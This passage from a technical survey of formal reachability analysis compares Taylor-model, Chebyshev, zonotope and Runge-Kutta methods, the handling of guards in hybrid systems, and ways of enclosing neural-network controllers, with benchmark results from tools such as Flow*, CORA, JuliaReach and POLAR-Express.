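| variable order | 437 s; 1.12 | 50 s; 1.58 |
| separate order for each variable | 404 s; 1.12 | 45 s; 1.61 |

All the variable settings saved time and gave wider enclosures. On the Rössler model, separate orders cut the time by three quarters and widened the enclosure by 15%.

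Raising the order doesn't always make a Taylor polynomial more accurate. A Taylor series converges only within a certain distance of its centre, and a wide set can extend beyond that distance. An example is 1/(1 + 25x²) for x between −1 and 1. Its Taylor polynomial of degree 10 around zero is about −9.4 million at x = 1, where the function is 1/26.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which approximate a function over a whole interval. For this function at degree 10, the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 3 × 10⁷ times as wide.

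The gain was much smaller in complete control loops, which Xie and Alanwar modelled in discrete time. At degree 4, the Chebyshev method could handle initial sets 1.02 to 1.67 times as wide as the Taylor method could, and the two were identical when the dynamics were polynomial. They attribute the remaining limit largely to wrapping, because their program still puts the errors in a box at every step.

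### The number of terms, and decomposition

High orders become expensive as the number of state variables grows. With time counted as a further variable, a single polynomial can have up to this many terms:

| State variables | Order 2 | Order 4 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 35 | 165 |
| 7 | 45 | 495 | 12,870 |
| 12 | 105 | 2,380 | 203,490 |
| 30 | 528 | 52,360 | 61,523,748 |

Each state variable needs its own polynomial. Moving small terms into the remainder doesn't avoid the cost, because Flow* has to compute them first.

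Chen and Sankaranarayanan reduce the number of variables by decomposing the system. One of their examples is a pair of coupled Van der Pol oscillators, where the first oscillator obeys

x₁′ = y₁, y₁′ = y₁ − y₁x₁² − 2x₁ + x₂.

The second pair has the same equations with the indices exchanged. The program replaces x₂ in the first pair with an unknown input that may vary freely within an interval, and does the same for x₁ in the second. Each pair then has its own, smaller flowpipe.

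For each time step, the program picks trial intervals for x₁ and x₂, computes both flowpipes, and checks that x₁ and x₂ stay within those intervals. If they do, each oscillator's real motion is among the inputs used to compute the other's flowpipe, so the enclosure is valid. The program can then narrow the intervals to the computed ranges and repeat the calculation. If the check fails, it widens the intervals or shortens the step.

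Decomposition loses the relation between x₁ and x₂, and the freely varying inputs add to the remainders. Chen and Sankaranarayanan therefore combine decomposition with symbolic remainders. They tested this on a model of three cars in a row with 12 state variables. The program had to predict all possible positions over the next 0.99 s before that time had passed, so that the middle car could still switch to a safe controller. It took 0.68 to 0.81 s, while the original Flow* took about ten times as long.

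### Splitting

Splitting divides the initial set into parts and analyses each part separately. If the rotating square starts as a 10 × 10 grid of small squares, re-boxing still makes each one 16 times as wide over a full turn, but together they cover a region only 2.5 times as wide as the original square. This takes a hundred runs, one for each small square. Smaller sets also make the nonlinear terms easier to approximate.

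For a pendulum on a spring, with four state variables, Chen split each variable's range into ten parts, giving 10,000 boxes. The interval program VNODE-LP took 1,218 s to process them all. Flow* took 532 s without splitting and produced comparable enclosures.

A program can save runs by splitting the initial set only where the analysis fails, and only along the widest side. Xie and Alanwar did this for the Taylor method in one of their tests, and the method needed 1.4 to 3 times as many runs as the Chebyshev method to cover the same initial sets. If a set needs splitting in n directions, halving it once in each can still produce 2ⁿ pieces.

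### Zonotopes, Runge-Kutta methods and JuliaReach

CORA mainly works with zonotopes. Multiplying a zonotope's centre and each of its generators by a matrix gives its exact image under that linear map. The rotating square is a zonotope with two generators, so CORA can rotate it without wrapping.

For a nonlinear plant, CORA can replace the equations in each step with a linear approximation and add a bound on the difference. Each bound adds generators, and CORA limits the zonotope order, which is the ratio of generators to variables. To stay within the limit, it replaces some generators with a simpler set that covers them, such as a box, and this brings wrapping back. *TERA* (2026), which introduces a Python framework for Taylor model analysis, lists both zonotopes and intervals among the sets that suffer from wrapping. For strongly nonlinear plants, CORA can also keep higher-order terms and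 use curved sets called polynomial zonotopes.

Symbolic remainders are closely related to this method. A sum of boxes, each transformed by a matrix, is a zonotope, and the limit on stored steps plays the same role as the zonotope order.

DynIbex uses Runge-Kutta methods, which evaluate the differential equation at several points within a step and combine the results with fixed weights. It applies them to sets instead of numbers and adds a guaranteed bound on the method's error. Its sets are also zonotopes, because it represents each quantity as a central value plus multiples of shared noise terms.

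JuliaReach's Taylor solver writes the solution as a polynomial in time whose coefficients are polynomials in the starting state's deviation from the centre of the initial set. It then computes a candidate remainder and validates it with the Picard operator, much as Flow* does.

In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach always used order 1 for the deviations. With seven state variables and order 3 in time, each polynomial has at most 32 terms, compared with 165 for a full polynomial of order 3. The remainder must cover any nonlinear dependence on the starting state, so the method depends on that nonlinearity being small.

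### Results from the 2026 competition

Geretti and colleagues report the 2026 results for nonlinear systems. One benchmark is the Laub-Loomis model of enzyme activity, which has seven variables. Each variable starts within a distance W of a given value, and the horizon is 20 units of time. The variable x₄ must stay below 4.5, or below 5 for the largest initial set. The table gives the computation time and the final width of the enclosure of x₄:

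| Tool | W = 0.01 | W = 0.05 | W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.1 s; 0.003 | 0.7 s; 0.019 | 0.9 s; 0.031 |
| CORA | 9.3 s; 0.004 | 17 s; 0.042 | 248 s; 0.060 |
| Ariadne | 24 s; 0.004 | 99 s; 0.029 | 299 s; 0.21 |
| DynIbex | 12 s; 0.01 | 29 s; 0.40 | 1,820 s; 2.07 |

The initial set is ten times as wide in each direction in the last column as in the first. JuliaReach's final width also grows about tenfold, while CORA's grows 15-fold, Ariadne's about 50-fold and DynIbex's about 200-fold. The true final width for W = 0.1 can't exceed JuliaReach's 0.031, so almost all of DynIbex's 2.07 is overestimation.

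The settings also changed with the size of the initial set. JuliaReach used order 7 in time for the smallest set. For the other two, it used order 3 and a much looser error tolerance, which helps explain why the larger sets took no longer. CORA used linear approximations for the first two sets and polynomial ones for the third. DynIbex used a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method and split the largest set 64 times. Ariadne used steps of up to 0.2 and allowed an error of 10⁻⁷ per step.

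Another benchmark is a pair of coupled Van der Pol oscillators. The coupling strength is an unknown constant between 1 and 3, and the initial set is fairly large. The tools had to show that the speeds y₁ and y₂ stay below 2.75 for 7 time units.

- JuliaReach needed 0.4 s, with order 4 in time.
- CORA needed 571 s. Its developers split the initial set into 13 subsets, used steps of 0.005 and a zonotope order of 100, and added two artificial guards to shrink the enclosure on the way.
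- DynIbex needed 1,028 s and 363 runs. It analysed only starting sets in which one variable had an extreme value, so this was not a direct analysis of the whole initial set.
- Ariadne did not finish in a reasonable time, because it would have had to split the set too often.

KeYmaera X, a theorem prover, handled simplified versions of both models for only the first 0.1 units of time.

Geretti and colleagues don't rank the tools, explaining that choosing common benchmarks required compromises that may favour some tools over others. The order changes from one problem to another. CORA was the fastest on a spacecraft rendezvous problem, taking 37 s to JuliaReach's 61 s, and was the only tool to solve a power-grid model.

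The tools also don't always prove the same thing. In a traffic benchmark, JuliaReach took 32 s and CORA 152 s. But JuliaReach doesn't support disturbances that vary over time, so its result covers only unknown disturbances that stay constant throughout the drive.

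## How are switches between modes handled?

When part of a flowpipe satisfies a guard, Flow* has to find the states that can switch, apply the reset to them, and start a new flowpipe in the next mode. Applying the reset is easy, because Taylor model arithmetic can substitute one polynomial into another. Finding the states is much harder, and *Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems with Nonlinear Guard Sets* (Kochdumper and Althoff, 2020) calls it the main difficulty in analysing hybrid systems.

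Switches at fixed times are easy to handle. In the cruise control loop, every trajectory reaches the guard τ = 0.1 at the same moment, so the program only has to set t to 0.1 in the Taylor model. But the thermostat's guard depends on the temperature, so warmer starting states reach it sooner. A flowpipe may then take many time steps to cross the guard, with each segment partly inside it and partly outside.

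Flow* limits the number of switches as well as the time horizon. In Chen's example of a ball that loses speed at each bounce, the model allows infinitely many bounces in a finite time, so a time limit alone would not stop the calculation.

### Why the intersection is awkward

A Taylor model is defined over a box of starting states and times. A guard keeps only part of that box, usually cut off along a curve, so the intersection of the Taylor model with the guard is generally not a Taylor model over a box.

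When a flowpipe meets a guard, Flow* looks for an ordinary Taylor model that contains the intersection. Chen and colleagues decided against storing the guard as an extra condition on the model because it was unclear how to do arithmetic or integration with such models, and because the program would still have to check whether any state meets all the stored conditions. Ariadne, by contrast, adds constraints to the initial set.

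### Domain contraction

Domain contraction keeps the polynomial and shrinks the box, removing starting states and times that cannot lead to the guard.

Suppose x′ = 1, so x = x₀ + t, with x₀ and t both between 0 and 1. The guard is x ≥ 1.5. Since t is at most 1, only starting states with x₀ ≥ 0.5 can reach the guard. Since x₀ is at most 1, no trajectory reaches it before t = 0.5. The contracted box is therefore the square [0.5, 1] × [0.5, 1], with area 0.25.

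The pairs (x₀, t) that satisfy the guard form a triangle with corners (0.5, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1). Its area is 0.125, so half of the square is spurious. For example, the square contains x₀ = t = 0.6, which gives x = 1.2 and doesn't satisfy the guard. No smaller box contains the triangle, so a better search can't remove this error. Cutting the square into four and dropping the quarter that touches the guard only at a corner reduces the spurious share to a third, but leaves three pieces to track.

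For nonlinear models, finding the smallest box is a hard optimisation problem. Chen and colleagues tried sum-of-squares programming, a method for bounding polynomials, and found it often slow. Its numerical errors could also make the result unsound. They use interval arithmetic and bisection instead. In the example, the search for the lower bound on x₀ goes like this:

- For x₀ between 0 and 0.5, x can reach 1.5, so the program keeps this half.
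- For x₀ between 0 and 0.25, x is at most 1.25, so the program discards this part.
- For x₀ between 0.25 and 0.375, x is at most 1.375, so the program discards this part too.

The search stops when the remaining interval is narrower than a chosen tolerance, and the program takes the interval's lower end. This value is slightly below 0.5, so the search never removes a state that can switch. If the contracted box is empty, the segment does not meet the guard.

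Bisection takes far fewer tests than cutting the whole box into small pieces. With four state variables and time, and a tolerance of 1% of each range, cutting up the whole box could produce 100⁵, or ten billion, pieces. Each round of bisection needs about seven tests for each of the ten bounds, and Chen repeats the rounds until the box stops shrinking noticeably. The same procedure cuts off the parts of a flowpipe that violate a mode's invariant.

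### Range over-approximation

In range over-approximation, the program encloses the states described by the Taylor model in a simpler shape, such as a polyhedron or a zonotope, intersects that shape with the guard, and converts the result back to a Taylor model.

The program can build a polyhedron by choosing several directions and bounding how far the set extends in each, or a zonotope by lowering the model to order 1. If the guard has flat faces, established methods can then enclose its intersection with the polyhedron or zonotope.

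In the example, the range of x is [0, 2], and its intersection with the guard is exactly [1.5, 2]. Domain contraction alone gives [1, 2]. But the interval [1.5, 2] no longer records which starting states led to the guard. This matters if there is a second variable, y, that starts equal to x₀ and never changes. The table compares the results when the simpler shape is an upright box:

| Method | States kept | Area |
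|---|---|---|
| Domain contraction | y and x − y both between 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 |
| Range over-approximation | x between 1.5 and 2, y between 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| Contraction, then range | x between 1.5 and 2, y between 0.5 and 1 | 0.25 |
| Exact intersection | x between 1.5 and 1 + y, y at most 1 | 0.125 |

Contraction alone keeps some states outside the guard, and the range method alone keeps values of y that cannot occur there. Flow* can combine the two methods, which removes both kinds of error, although the corner of the box beyond x = 1 + y is still spurious. *TERA*, the 2026 Python framework, also follows Chen's methods for guards and switches.

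### Merging the pieces

Suppose 20 segments of a flowpipe meet a guard, and the program starts a separate flowpipe from each. If the same happens to every new flowpipe at the next two switches, the program has 20³ = 8,000 flowpipes to compute after the third switch. Flow* can avoid this by enclosing all the pieces that meet the guard in one set before it applies the reset.

The shape of that set matters a lot. Ten unit squares in a diagonal row, each touching the next at a corner, have a total area of 10. The smallest upright box around them has area 100, while a rectangle tilted along the diagonal has area 20.

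Chen describes two ways to choose the orientation. One uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a sample of points varies most. The other picks from a list of candidate directions, such as those perpendicular to the faces of the guard or of the unsafe set, with priority given to directions that are nearly at right angles to each other and in which the pieces are thin. On a model with three variables, the first method took nearly 7 seconds and the second less than 1. Both produce a set with flat faces, which the program can write exactly as a Taylor model of order 1. The new polynomial doesn't refer to the original starting state, so merging also discards the dependence on that state that Taylor models normally preserve.

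Even when the plant is linear, a flat-faced enclosure can be a poor fit for the reachable set's intersection with the guard. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) gives an example where this intersection is far from convex. A constrained polynomial zonotope, a curved set with added equations, can represent such an intersection exactly with a single set.

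Kochdumper and Althoff merge reachable sets in two stages. Their program puts a box around each segment that meets the guard, contracts the box, and merges the contracted boxes in groups of limited size. It then intersects each merged box with the guard, applies the reset, and combines the resulting sets. For some curved guards, the intersection is exact. If the guard is the curve x₂ = 2x₁² and the box is [−1, 1] × [0, 2], the program replaces x₂ with 2x₁² and gets a Taylor model with no remainder.

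Other methods avoid the geometric intersection. Althoff and Krogh map the reachable set onto the guard with a nonlinear function. The HySon tool, presented by Bouissou, Chapoutot and Mimram in *Computing Flowpipe of Nonlinear Hybrid Systems with Numerical Methods*, continues the integration until every trajectory has crossed the guard. It then narrows the interval of crossing times by bisection and encloses all the states reached during that interval. This produces a single set, but the set is wide if the trajectories cross at very different times.

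On a water-tank model, HySon took 4.35 s and Flow* took 317 s. Bouissou and colleagues add that some examples work well in Flow* but not in HySon, especially those where many switches may happen at the same time. HySon also assumes that a switch happens as soon as its guard becomes true, whereas the thermostat may switch later.

### Trajectories that graze a guard

A trajectory can touch a guard almost tangentially, entering and leaving it within a single time step. A simulator that checks the guard only at the ends of the step would miss both crossings. An enclosure of all states reached during the step always includes them, but it may overlap the guard even when no trajectory does.

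HySon evaluates each guard as true, false or unknown for the whole set. If the guard is false at both ends of a step but unknown in between, HySon bisects the step to check whether a crossing occurs. If the result is still unknown, it follows both possibilities, one with the switch and one without. This is sound, but each unresolved case adds another branch.

### The glucose-control study of 2012

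Chen and colleagues tested their prototype on two schemes for controlling blood glucose in diabetic patients. The plant's three variables were the glucose level, the insulin level in the blood, and the insulin level in a separate compartment that delays its effect. A meal raised the inflow of glucose for 30 minutes, and the inflow then fell to zero over the next 90. They aimed to bound the glucose level over 360 minutes.

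One scheme used three formulas for the insulin infusion, depending on the glucose level, and the other used two. The meal had three phases, so the first scheme's hybrid automaton had nine modes and the second's had six. The program used order 9 and time steps of 0.02 minutes, and combined domain contraction with zonotopes.

| Scheme | Modes | Total time | Time spent on intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
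| Furler and colleagues | 9 | 2,138 s | 663 s |
| Fisher | 6 | 1,804 s | 443 s |

Computing guard intersections took 31% and 25% of the running time on the two models, so most of the time still went to integration. Ariadne stopped with an error on both models. In his 2015 thesis, Chen extended the horizon to 720 minutes and analysed three control strategies, one of which reads the glucose level only once every three hours.

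### A predator-prey model with a grazing guard

Geretti and colleagues include two tests of switching in the 2026 competition for nonlinear systems. One is the Lotka-Volterra model of prey x and predators y:

x′ = 3x − 3xy, y′ = xy − y.

The system's trajectories circle the point (1, 1). The guard is a circle of radius 0.161 around that point, and the system switches mode whenever it enters or leaves the circle. Both modes have the same equations and the switch changes no variable, so any widening of the enclosure at the guard is overestimation.

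The trajectories start at y = 1 with x between 1.288 and 1.312, and run for 3.64 units of time, about one full cycle. All of them pass through the circle on the lower side. On the upper side, the trajectory from x = 1.3 stays about 0.167 from the centre and misses the circle. Only trajectories that start below about x = 1.289, less than 5% of the initial set, cut into it there. (These figures follow from the quantity x − ln x + 3(y − ln y), which stays constant along each trajectory.)

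The tools therefore had to find trajectories with two crossings and trajectories with four, and to rule out any with an odd number. The smallest box around all the final states also had to have an area below 0.01.

| Tool | Time | Final area |
|---|---|---|
| JuliaReach | 1.6 s | 0.00009 |
| CORA | 9.6 s | 0.0089 |
| DynIbex | 21 s | 0.00065 |
| Ariadne | 81 s | 0.00025 |

All four tools met the requirements, but CORA's area was only just within the limit and was about 100 times as large as JuliaReach's. CORA used Kochdumper and Althoff's method for the circular guard. JuliaReach split the initial set into five intervals in each dimension and looked for sets that were not strictly outside the circle.

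### A spacecraft that may abort at any time

The other benchmark is a spacecraft approaching a space station. It starts 875 to 925 m from the station along one axis and 375 to 425 m along the other. The controller changes when the first distance falls to 100 m. The spacecraft may abort at any time between 120 and 150 minutes, and it then drifts without thrust.

The tools had to prove three things over 200 minutes. During the final approach, the spacecraft must stay inside a cone in front of the station and keep its speed below 3.3 m per minute. After an abort, it must not drift into a 2 m box around the target. The original speed limit was 3 m per minute, but a counterexample showed that the controller can exceed it.

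The guard for the abort has a simple shape, but it stays enabled for 30 minutes. CORA used steps of 0.05 minutes in the final approach, and at that step size 30 minutes contain 600 segments. Calculating the drift separately from each one would take a lot of computation.

DynIbex took 141 s, compared with 37 s for CORA and 61 s for JuliaReach. CORA intersected the sets with the guards as constrained zonotopes, then enclosed the results in a bundle of zonotopes, using principal component analysis to choose the directions. JuliaReach clustered the sets and enclosed positions and velocities separately, each in two dimensions. Ariadne failed because it could not recombine trajectories after the switch, and their number grew too large.

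## How is a neural network controller included in the calculation?

To analyse a loop with a neural network controller, a reachability tool alternates between the network and the plant. For the cruise control loop, each round covers one control step of 0.1 s:

1. Start from an enclosure of the states at the moment when the network reads them.
2. Compute an enclosure of the commands that the network can output for those states.
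3. Hold each command constant and compute a flowpipe for the plant over the next 0.1 s.
4. Use the enclosure at the end of that flowpipe to start the next round.

Fifty rounds cover the 5 s horizon. The result is sound if the network's enclosure and the plant's flowpipe are both sound. Flow* can treat the held command c as another state variable with c′ = 0, so step 3 needs no new method. The tools differ mainly in how they carry out step 2 and in how much information they pass to step 3 about which command belongs to which state.

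### Why a range of outputs is not enough

The simplest version of step 2 computes only the lowest and highest possible command. Suppose that in each control step a plant moves from x to

x⁺ = x + 0.5u,

and that the network computes u = −x. The true loop halves x at every step, so a state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

With intervals, x lies in [−1, 1] and so does u, which puts x⁺ in [−1.5, 1.5]. Each further step multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the enclosure is about [−58, 58]. A better analysis of the network's range would not help, because [−1, 1] is already exact. The enclosure grows because the calculation allows u = 1 when x = 1, although the network outputs −1 there. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) make the same objection to range methods in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. They point out that, except in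 pathological cases, a controller does not apply both of its extreme commands in every state.

Now suppose step 2 returns u = −x + e, where |e| ≤ 0.1. Then x⁺ = 0.5x + 0.5e, so if |x| ≤ r, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5r + 0.05. Starting from 1, the bound falls to 0.55, then 0.325, and approaches 0.1. Even this fairly crude formula for the network gives tighter bounds on x than the network's exact output range does.

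Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested the range method in *POLAR-Express* on 30 tasks by feeding output ranges from the network verifier α,β-CROWN into Flow*. This combination proved none of the requirements and disproved two. Their own tool, POLAR-Express, proved 26 and disproved the other four. On a cruise control task, the range method ran for 1,806 s and returned "unknown", while POLAR-Express took less than 3 s. α,β-CROWN is fast, but the wide enclosures it produced here slowed the plant calculation in every later step.

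So step 2 should enclose the network as a function:

N(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in the current enclosure.

This is the definition of a Taylor model, with the network in place of f. The program substitutes the Taylor model of the current state for x to express the command as a polynomial in the original starting state plus a remainder.

A ReLU network with two neurons can compute u = −x exactly, as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x). An analysis that handles the neurons one at a time doesn't account for how the two terms combine to give −x, so this network is a useful test.

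### Layers as differential equations

Verisig, which Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues presented in 2019, turns the network into something that Flow* can already integrate. Let z be the weighted sum that enters a neuron, and let the neuron output the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Now introduce an artificial time τ and the equation

s′ = z·s·(1 − s), s(0) = 1/2.

For a neuron that applies the sigmoid σ to z, the differential equation s′ = zs(1 − s) with s(0) = 1/2 has the solution s(τ) = σ(zτ), which equals the neuron's output at τ = 1. For the tanh function, the equation is s′ = z(1 − s²) with s(0) = 0.

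Each layer becomes a mode of a hybrid automaton. The reset on entering the mode computes the weighted sums, and Flow* then integrates the differential equations for one unit of artificial time while the plant's variables stay constant. The error bound is the remainder of that integration. This approach needs no separate theory of neural networks, but a network with five such layers that acts 50 times adds 250 integrations. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) lists the size of the resulting model as one limitation. The other is that the approach works only for sigmoid and tanh, since ReLU has no differential equation of this kind.

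### Polynomials fitted to the whole network

Sherlock, by Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, accepts only ReLU networks. It samples the network's outputs over the current enclosure, fits polynomials to them by regression, and then bounds the largest gap between the polynomials and the network. The restriction to ReLU helps with the last step because each neuron is either on or off, and a mixed-integer programming solver can search through these combinations. Using more polynomial pieces or higher degrees makes the gap smaller.

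ReachNN handles both kinds of network, and also networks that mix activation functions. It uses Bernstein polynomials. For a function f of one variable between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The formula needs only the values of f at d + 1 evenly spaced points and no derivatives, so kinks are allowed.

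The program can bound the error by measuring the gap between the polynomial and the network at sample points, then adding an allowance for the points in between. This requires a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much a function can change per unit of distance. If the samples are at the centers of m equal cells on an interval of width w, every point is within w/(2m) of a sample. The network and the polynomial can each change by at most L·w/(2m) over that distance, so the allowance is L·w/m. For u = −x on [−1, 1], the Bernstein polynomial is exactly −x and the measured gap is zero. With L = 1 and 100 samples, the allowance is 0.02 and the enclosure is −x + [−0.02, 0.02].

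That enclosure is excellent, but the samples have to fill the whole input space. At 100 samples per input, three inputs need a million samples and six need 10¹². Huang and colleagues also derive a theoretical bound and choose samples adaptively. On their benchmarks, ReachNN's approximations were comparable to or better than those of Sherlock and Verisig, but took longer to compute. Wang and colleagues later concluded that methods of this type cannot handle more than a few dimensions.

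### Taylor models passed through the layers

An activation function has only one input, however many inputs the network has. POLAR, which several of ReachNN's developers published in 2022, therefore approximates each neuron separately. For each layer, it does the following:

- It multiplies the incoming Taylor models by the weights and adds the constants.
- It bounds the range of each neuron's input.
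- It replaces the activation function on that range with a polynomial and an error interval.
- It substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into that polynomial.

The output of the last layer is a Taylor model of the command. Xin Chen, who developed Flow*, co-authored Sherlock, ReachNN and POLAR, which all use Taylor model flowpipes for the plant.

For each neuron, POLAR tries both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after the neuron's input is substituted into it. The polynomial that approximates the activation function more closely can still leave the larger remainder, because its coefficients also multiply the errors from earlier layers. POLAR also carries those errors through the layers as symbolic remainders, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

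POLAR-Express adds parallel computation and a tighter bound for ReLU. The Bernstein polynomial p of ReLU never lies below it, and the gap between them is largest at zero, so p(0) is the exact maximum and no sampling is necessary. On [−1, 1], the polynomial of degree 2 is (z + 1)²/4, and p(0) = 1/4. Moving it down by half the gap gives

ReLU(z) ∈ (z + 1)²/4 − 1/8 + [−1/8, 1/8].

The sampling method with 100 points would give an error interval of about [−0.265, 0.265], more than twice as wide. On one ReLU task, the change helped cut the running time from 7.1 to 1.8 s.

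In the two-neuron network, the squared terms cancel and leave u = −x + [−0.25, 0.25]. The bound on the state therefore falls from 1 to 0.625 in one step. The error shrinks with the set, and after ten steps the bound is about 0.009.

Verisig 2.0 also passes Taylor models through the layers and preconditions them to keep the remainders small. Like the original Verisig, it needs differentiable activation functions.

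### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the same purpose. An ordinary zonotope consists of the points c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + …, where each factor β varies freely between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also has generators multiplied by powers and products of further factors α. For example, the points (α, α² + 0.1β) form a band around a piece of a parabola.

The α part resembles the polynomial of a Taylor model, and the β part resembles the remainder. A linear layer transforms both parts exactly. CORA replaces each activation function with a polynomial and adds the approximation error as new generators. It can refine these approximations automatically. The method covers ReLU, sigmoid and tanh.

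The state and the command can share factors, which can rule out pairs such as x = 1 with u = 1. In the example with an error of 0.1, the state is x = α and the command is u = −α + 0.1β, which gives x⁺ = 0.5α + 0.05β. Wang and colleagues nevertheless class CORA with the range methods, because the factors don't represent the loop's original starting state. With a Taylor model from POLAR-Express, a user can insert a particular starting state and get a small box that contains the resulting state at any later time, which a polynomial zonotope doesn't generally allow.

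### The comparison of 2023

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other tools and tuned the settings for each task. The table shows results for five of the seven on two tasks, a cruise control loop with six variables and a quadrotor with twelve:

| Tool | Cruise control | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | verified, 2.8 s | verified, 529 s |
| CORA | verified, 3.7 s | enclosure missed simulated trajectories |
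| Verisig 2.0 | verified, 1,980 s | failed in the first control step, after 17,940 s |
| JuliaReach | unknown, 30 s | unknown, failed after 25 control steps |
| α,β-CROWN with Flow* | unknown, 1,806 s | unknown, failed after 3 control steps |

The CORA result on the quadrotor is the most serious failure in the table, because an enclosure that misses a simulated trajectory is unsound.

The developers of POLAR-Express ran this comparison themselves, and the other tools have changed since. In the 2026 competition, for instance, JuliaReach verified the cruise control benchmark in half a second.

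### CROWN-Reach and linear bounds

CROWN-Reach encloses the network's output between two linear functions. It builds on the same family of methods as α,β-CROWN, but it passes Flow* the linear functions themselves, not just their ranges.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how the bounds arise. If a ReLU neuron's input z ranges from l to h, and zero lies strictly between them, then

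αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, the neuron outputs exactly 0 or exactly z, and there is no error. Tanh, sigmoid, sine, products and many other operations have similar pairs of bounds.

The calculation then runs backwards from the output. To bound the output from above, it replaces each positively weighted neuron with its upper line and each negatively weighted neuron with its lower line. It writes the result in terms of the previous layer and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. The same procedure gives the ranges l and h for each neuron by treating that neuron as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient.

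The choice of α matters a great deal. For the two-neuron network on [−1, 1], the results are:

| α | Enclosure of u | Resulting range of u | Bound on the state after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x ± 0.5 | ±1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −x ± 0.5 | ±1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1.5x ± 0.5 | ±2 | 0.5 |

Setting α = 0 gives the exact range of u, but the state doesn't shrink at all. Setting α = 1 doubles the width of that range but gives an exact bound on the state. Tuning the bounds for the network alone can therefore make the closed-loop result worse.

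In this example the upper and lower lines are parallel, but in general their slopes differ. A Taylor model has only one polynomial, so the lines must have the same slope for the gap between them to serve as its remainder. Shen and Chou's tool DiffReach, described in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026), imposes a common slope. The command is then a·x + b plus an interval, and DiffReach substitutes the Taylor model of the state for x. CROWN-Reach also combines linear bounds with Taylor models symbolically, but its developers, Zhong and Zhang, were still preparing a paper on the details when Sasaki and colleagues reported the 2026 results.

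Shen and Chou give two reasons to prefer a linear enclosure to POLAR's polynomials, even though any curvature of the network within the enclosure ends up in the remainder. First, a forward pass with linear Taylor models approximates each layer without regard to the later ones, and the errors accumulate, while the backward pass takes the later layers into account and is often much tighter. Second, higher-degree polynomials can also be tight, but they scale poorly to large networks and are hard to run on graphics processors. When the linear bounds are still too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the initial set and processes many parts in parallel.

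### The trouble with ReLU kinks

The slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. A Taylor polynomial around any positive point is simply z, which is wrong for every negative z, however high its degree. Bernstein polynomials do converge, but slowly. The table shows the largest gap for ReLU on [−1, 1] and the resulting bound for the two-neuron loop, which would be 0.5 without any error:

| Degree | Largest gap | Bound on the state after one step |
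|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.594 |
| 8 | 0.137 | 0.568 |
| 16 | 0.098 | 0.549 |

Beyond degree 2, halving the gap takes roughly four times the degree.

Splitting works better here. If the program analyses [−1, 0] and [0, 1] separately, each neuron stays on one side of its kink and u = −x is exact in each half. In a larger network, each neuron's kink lies on a different surface in the state space, and these surfaces seldom line up with the sides of a box. Many boxes still contain a few kinks, but smaller boxes contain fewer, and each kink causes a smaller error.

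The TORA benchmark, in which a rotating arm steadies a cart on a spring, gives an idea of the computation required. JuliaReach had to split the initial set into 240 boxes for the ReLU controller and took 66 s. It needed no splitting for the two controllers with smooth activation functions and took 0.1 s for each. The tasks differed, since the ReLU controller had to keep the system safe for 20 s and the others had to reach a goal within 5 s. For the ReLU task, CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 12 parts.

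### Controllers that choose among a few actions

Some controllers pick from a short list of actions instead of computing a number such as an acceleration. The network scores each action, and the controller takes the one with the highest score. The command can therefore jump where the two highest scores are equal, and a polynomial cannot closely approximate a jump because it is continuous.

If one action has the highest score throughout the enclosure, the command is constant and the network contributes no error. CROWN-Reach relies on this in the VerticalCAS benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with nine possible advisories, such as "do not climb". At each control step, the tool bounds the scores and verifies that only one advisory is possible. JuliaReach and CORA have no built-in support for this benchmark, so their developers wrote special programs for it.

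Dependencies also matter in the check. Suppose two scores are x + 0.1 and x, with x between 0 and 1. Their ranges, [0.1, 1.1] and [0, 1], overlap almost completely, but the first score is always 0.1 higher. A program can prove this by bounding the difference of the scores as a single expression, but not by comparing the two ranges.

When the enclosure crosses a boundary between actions, a sound tool has to follow every possible action. Wang and colleagues treat the choice of action as a set of guarded transitions. For each action, POLAR-Express uses domain contraction to enclose the part of the Taylor model where the action's condition holds, as Flow* does for switches between modes. This approach has the usual difficulties of guards, including spurious states and a growing number of branches.

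One example is a quadrotor whose network chooses from a finite set of control actions. The quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 of a moving reference position along each axis for 30 control steps. POLAR-Express proved this in 13 s and Verisig 2.0 in 961 s. The range method returned "unknown" after about three hours, and the other tools in the comparison could not handle the task.

### What Chebyshev polynomials change

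The Chebyshev method of Xie and Alanwar leaves the rest of the calculation alone and changes only the polynomial that replaces each nonlinear function. For networks, the important case is the sigmoid. On the real line it is smooth everywhere, but in the complex plane it goes to infinity at πi and −πi. A Taylor series around zero therefore converges only for inputs smaller than π in size. If a neuron's input ranges over [−4, 4], a higher degree makes the Taylor polynomial worse:

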